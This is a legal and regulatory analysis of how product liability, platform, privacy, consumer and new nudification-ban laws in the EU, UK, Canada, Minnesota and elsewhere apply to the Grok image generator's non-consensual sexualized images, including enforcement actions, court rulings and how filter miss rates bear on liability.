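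xAI added that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the US clearinghouse, leading to at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports. Investigations take time, and one person may be the subject of many reports, so the ratio doesn't show how many reports were useful. The totals do show that xAI detects a great deal of this material.

### The revised EU directive

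The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that people use over the internet. It excludes pure information, such as the contents of a media file. A generator is therefore a product, but a picture it makes probably isn't, so a claimant would have to base her case on the generator.

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It doesn't cover Grok's images from last winter, and the EU's 1985 directive still governs older products. A substantially modified product counts as new, even if the change is a software update, so a major new version of an existing generator could come under the new rules.

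A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. This resembles the consumer-expectations test but is based on what the public can expect, which suits bystanders better. The claimant doesn't have to propose an alternative design, but a product isn't defective just because a better one exists. Showing that ChatGPT refused a request that Grok fulfilled would therefore not be enough.

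Several rules would help someone suing a provider. If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its filter logs, and will presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage she suffered. Lawyers will surely argue that the EU's new ban on generators of intimate images is such a requirement, but no court has tested this. If a third party, such as the user, contributed to the damage, that doesn't reduce the company's liability.

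The directive contains a narrow form of the argument that failures are limits of the technology. A company normally escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defense wouldn't help much with image filters, because providers know that their filters miss some requests, and the defense doesn't cover known defects that are difficult to repair.

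The main obstacle is that the directive covers only certain kinds of damage: death, personal injury, damaged property, and lost or corrupted data that the owner doesn't use for work. Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". The recitals, which explain how to read the directive, describe this as certified damage that affects the victim's general state of health and could require therapy or medical treatment. A woman who develops post-traumatic stress disorder after finding fake nudes of herself could therefore claim, but not one who is humiliated and sleeps badly for a week without having a recognized condition. A person who qualifies can also recover lost pay and, where national law allows, compensation for suffering.

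The recitals also state that privacy infringements, discrimination and purely financial losses do not by themselves trigger liability. This excludes the most typical harm from a non-consensual image, unless the image also makes the victim ill. It also excludes nearly all biased output, such as pictures of doctors that rarely show women. A boy's suicide after conversations with a chatbot would fit the directive much better, if his parents could prove a defect caused it.

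In 2025 the European Commission dropped its proposal for a separate AI liability directive, which would have made other claims against AI companies, including discrimination claims, easier to prove. The product directive leaves other rights to compensation intact, so a woman can still bring a claim under privacy law if a generator alters her image without damaging her health.

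## Failures as breaches of platform, privacy and consumer law

Regulators can act against a company without first finding someone whose health was harmed. Since January 2026 they have opened cases over Grok's images under laws on social networks, personal data and consumer protection, none of which was written for image generators. A filter's failure to block an image breaks these laws only if it also breaches a more general duty, such as assessing the risks of a new function, having a lawful reason to process someone's photo, or removing a picture by a deadline. By early December, Canada's privacy commissioner seemed to be the only regulator to have published a finding on the images.

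### Risk assessment under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms such as X to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services at least once a year. These risks include the spread of illegal content and effects on gender-based violence. A platform must also assess any new function that could critically affect these risks before launching it. On January 26 the European Commission opened a case to find out whether X had met these requirements for Grok, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* identifies the main provisions as Articles 34 and 35, on assessing and reducing risks.

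For a case like this, X's own documents matter more than a count of images. Vergnolle examined the company's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok. They treated protecting minors mostly as a matter of age checks and platform access. In one, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread a "low risk item".

Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered every version of Grok, because each is either part of X's service or a system related to that service. X could answer that Grok belongs to a sister company. Vergnolle's argument is convincing for the chat window inside X, which X Corp. itself provides, but less obviously so for @Grok, which xAI operates and describes as being much like any other account. However, the DSA also covers risks that come from how people use a platform, and X could hardly overlook an account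 that posted 4.4 million images in nine days.

The Commission's case against Meta over scam advertisements suggests what evidence it wants. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had not properly analyzed scammers' recurring tactics or adapted its measures against fake accounts, while the risk stayed largely unchanged through four annual reports. If X never assessed Grok, inadequate risk assessment should be easier to prove against X than against Meta. The Commission would still have to show that X's safeguards were inadequate, and the warnings that X's staff gave management would help it do so.

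The Commission can fine X up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. It first has to send X its preliminary findings and let the company see the file and reply. The Grok case was still undecided when Vergnolle wrote about it on December 3, and the Commission's first case against X took two years.

That first case ended in a €120 million fine on December 5, 2025, weeks before the surge of Grok images, and was unrelated to them. It concerned X's advertising database, researchers' access to data, and the paid blue checkmark, which deceived users about who was behind an account (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, 2026). In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposals for correcting the breaches (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026).

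X is nevertheless asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X. A department official accused the Commission of "regulatory overreach" against American companies outside its jurisdiction (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Other US officials have called the DSA online censorship. The Commission replied that the EU has a sovereign right to make laws that protect its citizens.

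The jurisdiction argument also matters for Grok, because a court that accepted it might limit what the Commission can do about the images. The censorship argument is weak for sexual images of children, which are illegal in the United States as well, but stronger for bikini pictures of adults, whose legality varies by country.

### Britain's Online Safety Act and the private chatbot

The UK's Online Safety Act requires services where users share material to assess risks and take proportionate measures to keep people from encountering illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. They must also have systems that minimize how long such content stays up. Ofcom, the communications regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened an investigation a week later. Ofcom (2026) called X's January 14 restrictions "a welcome development" but continued the investigation.

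Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For serious, continuing violations, it can ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw or internet providers to block the site. Ofcom first needs reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, and then has to give X a chance to respond. Relevant evidence would include the dates of X's risk assessments, the measures in place at the time, and how long X took to remove pictures after learning of them.

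In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that some pornography behind X's age gates had been visible, under specific conditions, to accounts whose owners had not proved they were adults. This fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed it, so Ofcom stopped investigating whether X had met its duties to protect children from harmful content, without making a finding. Ofcom had issued no provisional decision on illegal content by mid-October and promised another update before the end of the year.

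The UK's Online Safety Act has a large gap for chatbots that people use alone. If a man tags @Grok to edit a beach photo of his neighbor and the edited picture appears in a public thread, Ofcom can examine what X did to prevent it. If he makes the same picture in the Grok app and keeps it to himself, the Act's rules on illegal content don't apply to xAI. If the picture is pornographic, xAI may have to check that he is an adult, which keeps children away from pornography but doesn't protect the neighbor.

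Ofcom (2026) said in February that, for this reason, it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. It was still considering a case about xAI's age checks. Changing the scope of the Act is a matter for the government and Parliament.

PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) reports that Elon Musk has accused the UK of wanting to suppress free speech. Ofcom takes part of that concern seriously, saying that the law sets a high bar for blocking a site and that it is unlikely to seek blocks routinely, given their effect on freedom of expression. Investigating whether X kept illegal pictures off its service interferes with speech much less than blocking X would.

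### Data protection in Europe

Data protection law covers the private pictures that the Online Safety Act misses. A photo of an identifiable person is personal data, and European regulators treat an edited version the same way, even though the body in it is invented. A company needs a legal basis to process such data whether the result is nude or only humiliating, so a bikini edit can violate data protection law even if it meets no definition of an intimate image.

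The UK's Information Commissioner's Office opened investigations of X and xAI on February 3. It is looking at how the companies developed and deployed Grok, whether they processed personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they had built in safeguards against harmful edits. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead EU regulator for X, followed two weeks later with an inquiry into X's Irish company. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists the four articles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) at issue:

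- Article 5 contains the general principles, such as fairness.
- Article 6 requires a legal basis for the processing.
- Article 25 requires companies to design data protection into their products.
- Article 35 requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing.

Each use of a photo needs a legal basis, while the last two articles concern what X did before launch. Fines can reach 4 percent of worldwide turnover for breaches of Articles 5 and 6, and 2 percent for the other two. The UK's version of the GDPR has similar limits. Neither regulator seems to have published a decision yet.

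In December 2025, Italy's data protection authority said that makers of deepfakes need a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR and must also meet one of the stricter conditions for sensitive data. In January 2026, it warned that Grok's images could involve serious GDPR violations and even crimes.

### The Canadian finding

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found in June that X Corp. and xAI had broken the country's private-sector privacy law. The companies had no valid consent from the people in the pictures, and they had processed personal information for a purpose that a reasonable person would consider inappropriate.

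A deepfake that appears to be about a specific person is that person's personal information, even if everything it shows is false. The law requires express consent for sexualized deepfakes because they are sensitive, they can damage people's reputations or lead to job loss, and people who post vacation photos don't expect strangers to turn them into sexualized images. The companies admitted that they had no process for obtaining this consent.

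The companies argued that they didn't need one, because users "bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate". They said that the user was collecting and using the photo, for personal or artistic purposes that the law exempts. The Commissioner rejected this argument because the companies had developed and hosted the tool and offered it commercially. The argument would probably fail in Europe too. The GDPR also exempts purely personal activities, but its preamble states that companies providing the means for them are not exempt.

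On the second violation, the Commissioner accepted that image editing is a legitimate business but found that this did not extend to non-consensual sexual images. The companies could have offered editing with strong safeguards from the start, at a comparable cost and with comparable benefits. The harm to the people pictured therefore far outweighed the benefit to the companies.

The Commissioner conceded that verifying consent might be impractical on a service like X but held that "operational challenges in monitoring compliance do not justify reducing obligations". A company that can't verify consent must then prevent the pictures by other means. A filter's inability to detect consent therefore doesn't excuse xAI, which knew about that limit when it chose to launch photo editing. Samra, a lawyer at the firm Gowling WLG, concludes that developers may have to answer for foreseeable misuse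 as well as intended use.

The companies' own risk assessments also counted against them. X Corp. had assessed the image model that Grok used from December 2024 but didn't update the assessment for its successor, Grok Imagine, until March 2026, when the new model had been running for about eight months. In the update, X Corp. claimed that the events of December showed "the effectiveness of this incident response protocol". The Commissioner disagreed, because the companies had taken more than ten days to introduce technical measures.

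Both companies rejected the findings and maintained that they were taking all reasonable steps. The Commissioner classified the complaint as well-founded but unresolved. He reached a conclusion faster than the other regulators but had the least power to enforce it. He can't fine the companies or order them to do anything, as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) acknowledges in calling for a stronger law.

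### Jess Asato's claim

People depicted in the images can also sue under privacy law themselves. On June 3 Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament, sued xAI in London for misuse of private information, alleging that people had used Grok to make fake sexualized images of her. A court hearing such a claim first considers whether the claimant had a reasonable expectation of privacy, then weighs it against the defendant's freedom of expression. English courts have accepted that information can be private even if it is false, so it is not a defense simply to say that the images are fake. Asato doesn't have to show a medical condition, which the EU's product liability rules would require.

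xAI may argue, as it did in Canada, that any misuse was the user's. A ruling on that point would matter to many other people, because a successful claim can bring damages and an injunction. There is no reported judgment so far.

### The Take It Down Act and bikini pictures

The 48-hour removal duty in the US Take It Down Act is much simpler to apply than these privacy laws. It also covers duplicates of the reported picture, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing the duty on May 19, 2026, and can seek $53,088 per violation. A platform that ignored 1,000 valid requests could face penalties of about $53 million.

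To show a breach, the FTC needs little more than the request, the time the platform received it, and proof that the picture was still up 48 hours later. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests that platforms number each request and send the victim updates, which would also create this evidence. Victims can report a platform on a website the FTC set up for this (FTC (2026)), and the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained in September what to do if the deadline passes.

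Before the Take It Down Act's compliance deadline, the FTC sent reminders to large companies, including X (ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026)). It then warned 12 nudification companies that they appeared to lack a way for victims to request removal, according to its announcement. A nudification service could satisfy this part of the Act by adding a working removal form, though other laws may prohibit what it sells. The FTC does not seem to have sued anyone under the Act yet.

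An ordinary bikini edit almost certainly falls outside the Act. Its definition, which Congress took from a 2022 law, covers uncovered genitals, the pubic area, the anus, or the nipple of a woman or a girl past puberty. It also covers sexual fluids on a person's body and sexually explicit conduct. An opaque bikini hides all these body parts. A transparent one might not, and Grok's pictures of women covered in something meant to look like semen could qualify even if the women were fully dressed, as long as the pictures looked authentic.

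The Act would have done little for many of Grok's targets, such as the first plaintiff in *Doe v. X.AI*. X left the bikini picture of her up for three days, longer than the Act now allows for an intimate image. The removal duty didn't apply in January, and X could still refuse such a request today because the picture shows none of the listed body parts. British law is somewhat broader, since it treats body parts covered only by underwear as exposed, but a court might have to decide whether a string bikini is close enough to underwear.

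The Act can also lead to wrongful removals. A platform is not liable for taking down a lawful picture in good faith, but it risks a penalty if it leaves an unlawful one up. Most companies will presumably delete the picture when a request is doubtful and they have only two days to act on it.

### Consumer protection cases in the United States

Consumer law allows officials to act on pictures that the Take It Down Act doesn't cover. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of xAI on January 14 and sent the company a letter two days later demanding that it stop. The state's unfair competition law lets him sue over any business practice that breaks another law and seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. He does not appear to have sued so far.

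Baltimore has sued under consumer protection law, and Oregon and Virginia filed their own suits over the images in November. A deception claim depends on the difference between what a company told its customers and what it knew. If xAI or X presented the service as safe while X's staff were warning management about illegal images, that could be a violation regardless of how well the filter worked. An unfairness claim would depend more on the harm and on whether users could reasonably have avoided it. A woman who posts an ordinary photo on X can do little to prevent a stranger's request to @Grok, other than not posting.

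### Blocks and criminal inquiries

Three Southeast Asian governments blocked Grok long before any court acted. Indonesia blocked it on January 10 and restored access on February 1. Malaysia blocked it on January 11 and lifted the block 12 days later, after X announced additional safeguards. The Philippines blocked it on January 16, citing its laws on child pornography and cybercrime, and restored access five days later, when xAI promised to remove certain tools.

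None of these governments had to establish how the filters had failed, and each could put immediate pressure on the company. It is hard to tell how much the blocks achieved, because X announced its main restrictions on January 14 under pressure from many countries at once. The promises that ended the blocks also didn't reliably describe how the product behaved. AI Forensics found that Grok could still sexualize people on January 20, the day before the Philippines restored access, although the group didn't test the service there. A block also stops every harmless request along with the prohibited ones.

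Other authorities used slower means. India formally notified X that the company had failed in its duty of due diligence, and French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. In February, investigators searched X's Paris offices in an inquiry that began with X's algorithms and expanded to include the deepfakes. Prosecutors summoned Musk to a hearing on April 20. He didn't attend, and they said his absence would not stop the investigation.

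### Duties about process and duties about results

Under some of these laws, whether a company is in breach depends mainly on whether it took adequate precautions. Under others, the company's efforts matter less than whether something unlawful happened or stayed online.

| Law | What the authority has to show | Is one missed image enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | X failed to assess a systemic risk or to take adequate measures against it | No |
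| Online Safety Act | X's risk assessment, preventive measures or removal systems were inadequate | Probably not |
| GDPR, legal basis | The company had no lawful reason to process the photo | In principle, yes |
| GDPR, design and impact assessment | The company neglected safeguards or the assessment | No |
| Canadian privacy law, consent | The company lacked the person's valid consent | In principle, yes |
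| Canadian privacy law, purpose | A reasonable person would find the processing inappropriate | Probably not |
| Take It Down Act | An intimate image was still online 48 hours after a valid request | Yes, if the platform left it up |
| US consumer protection law | The company deceived or unfairly harmed consumers | Usually not |

Suppose a generator's filter misses 10 of 1,000 prohibited requests in a day, and the resulting pictures appear on a social network. Under the DSA or the Online Safety Act, the regulator has to judge whether reasonable measures would have stopped more of them. The company can argue about the state of the technology, the cost, and the harmless requests that a stricter filter would block. Under Canada's consent rule, all 10 pictures may be violations even if no company had a better filter. The Take It Down Act doesn't require the platform to remove any of them until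 a victim complains, but the platform then violates the Act if it leaves even one reported picture up for more than 48 hours.

A removal deadline is therefore easy to enforce but does little to prevent the harm. A platform complies fully if it deletes each reported picture after 47 hours, but the victim's colleagues may all have seen the picture by then. Each victim also has to find the picture and file a request, which is hard when one account posts hundreds of thousands of images a day.

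Duties to take precautions can prevent pictures from being made, but companies can more easily object that these duties are disproportionate. X and xAI told the Canadian Commissioner that the recommended suspension of Grok Imagine was unwarranted because they had introduced new safeguards. The objection has some merit, since the suspension would also have blocked landscapes and cartoons. Suspending only the editing of real people's photos would have addressed most of the objection. But the companies offered little evidence that the new safeguards worked, and without such evidence a regulator can't judge whether a milder measure would be enough.

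Such duties also give companies a reason to produce reassuring documents. X rated the spread of child abuse material a low risk, xAI gave occasional sexualized deepfakes the same rating, and X later cited the scandal as proof that its response worked. A regulator that only checked whether the assessments existed would have missed the problem, so regulators have to compare the assessments with what the product does.

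## Laws that ban generating intimate images

The laws that regulators have so far used against Grok apply to image generators only indirectly. The Digital Services Act, for example, concerns a platform's risks, and the Take It Down Act applies only once someone has published an image. Legislators in the EU, Minnesota and the UK have since written rules about generating intimate images. The EU holds providers responsible for poor safeguards, Minnesota holds them responsible for each image, and the UK mostly punishes the person who requested the image.

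### What the EU bans

The EU's ban began as a Spanish proposal, according to drafting comments published by the Council of the European Union. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* attributes its inclusion in the AI Act to a scandal and 57 members of the European Parliament. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds prohibitions on generating realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without consent and on generating child sexual abuse material.

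A provider breaks the rule if it offers a system intended for such material. It also breaks the rule if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome of the system without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Deployers, meaning those who use a system under their own authority, break it only if they set out to make such material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a man who uses an app at home to generate a nude image of his neighbor doesn't violate this ban, though he may well be committing a crime under national law.

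The amendment doesn't define an "identifiable natural person". EU data protection law treats people as identifiable if someone can single them out directly or indirectly, and courts will probably use that meaning, so a distinctive tattoo might identify someone whose face isn't shown. The preamble, in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, adds that a depiction can be realistic even if it doesn't match the person's actual body. A provider therefore can't defend a fake nude by pointing out that the body isn't the person's own.

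Consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" and must cover the particular generation or edit. For example, a woman who posed for a swimwear catalog has not consented to an AI-generated nude of herself. A service intended for nude edits needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent, while a general image editor can simply refuse all such edits.

The ban covers images of sexually explicit activity and of the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. It doesn't cover other partial nudity. The ban, which the Grok scandal helped to produce, would therefore probably allow most of the bikini pictures that started the scandal, though not those in which a string bikini leaves the buttocks exposed.

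Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies. National authorities enforce the rule against many providers, but the European Commission takes over if the generator is part of a very large platform, as Grok is on X. According to the preamble, the Commission should start with the platform's own risk assessments under the Digital Services Act. Vergnolle found that X's annual reports did not mention Grok.

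### A filter that misses 1 request in 200

Suppose a general image editor handles a million edits a day in the EU, and 2,000 of them are attempts to undress a real person. Its filters stop 99.5 percent of those attempts and miss 10. Whether the provider has broken the law depends on more than the number of misses.

The provider didn't build the editor for this purpose, so the test for general tools decides the case. The outcome is foreseeable because the provider could predict it from its own tests. It is less clear whether the outcome is reproducible. If the misses are scattered at random, someone who repeats a successful request will usually get a refusal. But if a user tries 20 different wordings and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 10 percent. According to the preamble, providers should allow for foreseeable attempts to get around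 the safeguards, so a regulator could reasonably count success through rewording too.

The article and the preamble set different standards for whether safeguards are reasonable and adequate. The article requires them to "reliably prevent" the material, while the preamble is milder and accepts state-of-the-art measures that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood. A provider will cite the preamble, and its opponents will cite the article, which is the binding text. The milder reading seems more likely to prevail, because no known filter catches everything and the legislature evidently didn't mean to ban every image editor.

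On that reading, the provider is probably within the law if its miss rate is about as low as available methods allow and it promptly fixes the gaps that people report. The same 10 pictures a day could be a violation if they all came from one edit button that skips the output classifier, or if they came from a prompt wording that a victim reported three weeks ago and that still works. They could also be a violation if an available classifier would have cut the number to one a day while blocking few additional harmless edits.

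The provider therefore needs records that separate these possibilities. An average miss rate is not enough, especially from a small test. If testers send 1,000 prohibited requests and five succeed, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.2 percent. A useful record would contain:

- dated tests from before launch and after each major update, for every entry point
- separate results for edits of uploaded photos, since those nearly always show real people
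- results for reworded and repeated requests
- a comparison with other available filters, including how many harmless edits each one blocks
- a log of reported misuse, with the date of each report and each repair

OpenAI's published figures for Images 2.5 give no separate rate for non-consensual images of real people, so they don't show how often the system produces them. The company may have better figures internally. Testers can use photos of consenting adults, but tests for child abuse material are legally dangerous. The law's preamble allows such tests where national law provides a defense, so the same test could be lawful in one member state and risky in another.

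The standard is hard to apply to open-weight models. The law covers a model that, as downloaded, undresses people on a plain request if its developer added no adequate safeguards. If users first have to train the model on 20 photos of a particular woman, the developer can argue that this is a "significant technical modification", although such training now takes little effort. The preamble also treats open-source distribution as a factor in deciding which repairs are reasonable.

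### Minnesota's ban

The Minnesota Legislature's *An act relating to commerce; prohibiting access to nudification technology* forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service to "allow a user" to nudify an image with it. The law has no test based on the service's safeguards. Nudifying an image of an identifiable person means showing an intimate part that the original didn't show, so realistically that a reasonable person would believe it belongs to the person pictured. People are identifiable if they or someone else can recognize them, or if personal information appears with the image.

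The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person depicted can sue for up to three times their actual losses, including mental anguish, and for punitive damages. The law also bans advertising such services. It contains no exception for consent and no defense for providers with good filters. It exempts tools that require substantial human skill, which is meant to exclude ordinary photo-editing software.

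Minnesota's list of body parts is broader than the EU's. The law refers to the state's criminal code, which includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast, without limiting the last to women. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the law covers a picture that puts a fully clothed person in a Speedo. If courts agree, Minnesota's law would cover many of the bikini edits that the EU's ban leaves out.

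### xAI's challenge

Minnesota's bill passed with one vote against it across both chambers, and the governor signed it on May 7, 2026. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricts free speech. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that xAI describes the law as imposing strict liability, meaning that a company is responsible whether or not it knew about the image.

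The state replied that xAI is not the one speaking, because Grok Imagine is a tool and users create the pictures. It argued that a ban on a function of the tool regulates conduct. It added that xAI can't defend its users' right to make nudified pictures while claiming that it bans and even sues users who make them.

That reply may cause trouble for the state later. Minnesota's law leaves Section 230 intact, so if users create the pictures, xAI can claim the statute's protection for content that others provide. If xAI creates them, its Section 230 defense is weaker, but it has a stronger claim to a free-speech interest of its own. xAI has a similar difficulty, because the argument that helps it most in Minnesota could hurt it in the product liability suits.

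On August 18 the US Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI's position. Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI's Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* reports that the department argued that federal laws already address many of the same harms more narrowly, and warned that differing state rules could slow the industry. The department didn't ask the judge to block the law. It is right that the Take It Down Act is narrower, which is also why Minnesota passed its own law.

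Klasfeld (2026), in *Saturday Rewind*, asks whether the department was doing a favor for Elon Musk, the president's largest donor. The administration's general opposition to state AI rules could explain the filing on its own, though a favor is still possible.

### Judge Frank's refusal and the appeal

On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI nudification while xAI's suit continues. He reasoned that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would not have waited nearly three months to sue, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", noting that xAI didn't dispute the state's interest in curbing nudified images.

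Frank did not rule on whether the law is constitutional. He also did not discuss xAI's chances of winning that argument, and xAI appealed the same day (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). Frank then refused to suspend the law during the appeal (Miller, 2026, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*).

The Eighth Circuit Court of Appeals disagreed and put the law on hold on October 2 while xAI's case proceeds, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to CBS Minnesota reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

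Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in February the same court refused to block Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes because a state legislator had waited 16 months to ask. The judges may have considered three months a much smaller delay, or they may have doubts about the nudification law itself. Because they gave no reasons, the order is weak evidence of how they will rule on free speech. It is also unclear whom the order protects, since news reports describe the whole law as paused, but xAI had originally asked the court only to block enforcement against itself.

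### The UK's offences

The UK has targeted users first. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, it is a crime in England and Wales to intentionally create a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, unless the creator reasonably believed the adult had consented. Asking for such an image is also an offence, even if nobody makes it. These offences took effect in February 2026, after the Grok scandal. A court can impose a fine, a short prison sentence or both.

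In England, a person who uses a generator to make an intimate image of a neighbor without consent commits a crime, even if they never show it to anyone. They may commit one even if the generator refuses, and the provider's log of the blocked request then becomes evidence. The law can be enforced only if somebody discovers the offence. It also does little to make providers improve their filters, since the offence is the user's.

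A ban on supplying the tools was meant to fill part of that gap. In January 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the government would use the Crime and Policing Bill, then before Parliament, to criminalize the supply of nudification tools. The bill also included an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, of making or distributing AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse material. The government described the nudification offence as aimed at tools built for that purpose. On that description it would cover a website that sells fake nudes, but not a general editor with a poor filter, which the EU's safeguards test was written to cover.

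### Strict liability and a safeguards standard

The table compares the three sets of rules that legislators have enacted.

| | EU ban | Minnesota's law | UK creation offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can break it | Providers, and professional users who make such images on purpose | Owners and operators of the service, and its advertisers | People who make or request an image |
| Does consent make the image lawful? | Yes, for adults | No | Yes |
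| Does one missed image put the provider in breach? | Probably not | Apparently | No |
| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7% of turnover | $500,000 per access, download or use, plus damages | Fine, short prison sentence or both |
| Status in early December 2026 | Applies since December 2 | On hold since October 2 | In force since February |

Strict liability is much easier to enforce. Minnesota's attorney general would have to prove that a particular service made a prohibited picture, but would not need its thresholds, test results or logs. The victim has a claim even if the provider did everything anyone could reasonably expect. The EU's rule may give the 10 people whose pictures get past the filter each day no claim against a careful provider.

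Strict liability also gives providers a reason to keep improving their filters, because each image that a filter stops removes a possible penalty. Under a safeguards standard, a provider that already meets the state of the art has less reason to improve its filter, and might even prefer that the state of the art not advance.

The cost can be very high, though. The editor in the earlier example misses 10 images per million edits. At Minnesota's maximum penalty, that comes to $5,000,000, or $5 for every edit, including edits of landscapes. TechSpot reports that xAI made a similar calculation, in which 100,000 images would cost a company $50 billion. A court is unlikely to impose the maximum every time. At $10,000 per image, the cost would be 10 cents per edit, which a paid service could afford. But a company can't know in advance which figure a court will choose, so the cautious response is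 to switch off photo editing of people altogether.

Grok seems to have changed in Minnesota before the September ruling, according to Ticong (2026) in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*. For a victim, the law arguably worked as intended. The change also supports the state's claim that xAI can disable the relevant functions selectively, which makes it harder for xAI to argue that compliance is impossible.

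The scope of Minnesota's law depends largely on the word "allow". A court could decide that a company violates the law only if it knowingly leaves the function available, which would bring the law closer to the EU's. The state has not argued for that reading. At the August hearing, its lawyer said that terms of service are not enough if users can still generate the images.

### Vague words, lawful pictures and overblocking

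The EU's standard is the vaguer of the two. A startup can't tell from "reasonable", "adequate" and "sufficiently reduce" whether a miss rate of 0.5 percent is good enough, and the answer will change as filters improve. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects that legislators rushed the bans and bypassed the AI Act's procedure for reviewing its list of prohibitions. A slower process might have produced clearer terms. But a fixed miss rate would also have problems, because the measured rate depends on which requests the testers choose.

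Some critics had asked for such flexibility. In April, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), of the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, urged legislators to define consent precisely, limit liability to systems without adequate safeguards, and avoid endangering open-source development. The final text largely adopts the first two recommendations and makes some allowance for the third.

The vaguest term in Minnesota's law is "technical skill", which requires a "substantial application" of individual skill and judgment in controlling the output. A user who spends an evening refining 200 prompts might claim to meet that test, and a service that required such effort might claim the exemption.

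The objection about lawful adult content is more serious in Minnesota, because the ban there applies even when the person depicted consents. xAI's lawyer, Robert Dunn, told the court, "The state would punish xAI for allowing a user to nudify themselves." The state answers that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. That works for most people, but not for a patient who wants a realistic preview of breast reconstruction. The EU's ban expressly allows consensual medical simulations and clothing try-on tools.

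Satire raises a similar problem. The Minnesota branch of the American Civil Liberties Union and the free-speech organization FIRE have expressed concerns about the law's reach, and Klasfeld notes that it lacks the federal exception for matters of public concern. xAI gives the example of a picture that turns a politician into a shirtless strongman. The state replies that the law exempts parody, because nobody would take it for fact, and that people may make such a picture as long as they use something like Photoshop instead of an automatic tool. These replies don't fit together well, because the choice of tool wouldn't matter if the picture were exempt as parody.

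Victims and legislators reply that losing these pictures is a small sacrifice. Three women told a Minnesota House committee that a man they had known and trusted had used AI to make pornographic images of them and dozens of others. One of them, Megan Hurley, missed two months of work and went into debt. Another, Jessica Guistolise, testified that he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account, and that she will have to tell prospective employers about the images because she doesn't know where they are. RAINN, the organization that runs the US sexual assault hotline, told legislators that more than half of victims don't know who made their images, which limits the effect of laws that punish only the user.

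The state cites research that around 95 percent of deepfakes and manipulated images are non-consensual and sexually explicit. This figure is probably a poor guide to how many consensual edits the law would prevent, because researchers mostly count images they can find, and people rarely publish nude edits of themselves. Still, private, consensual edits of this kind seem unlikely to be common enough to outweigh the harm from non-consensual ones.

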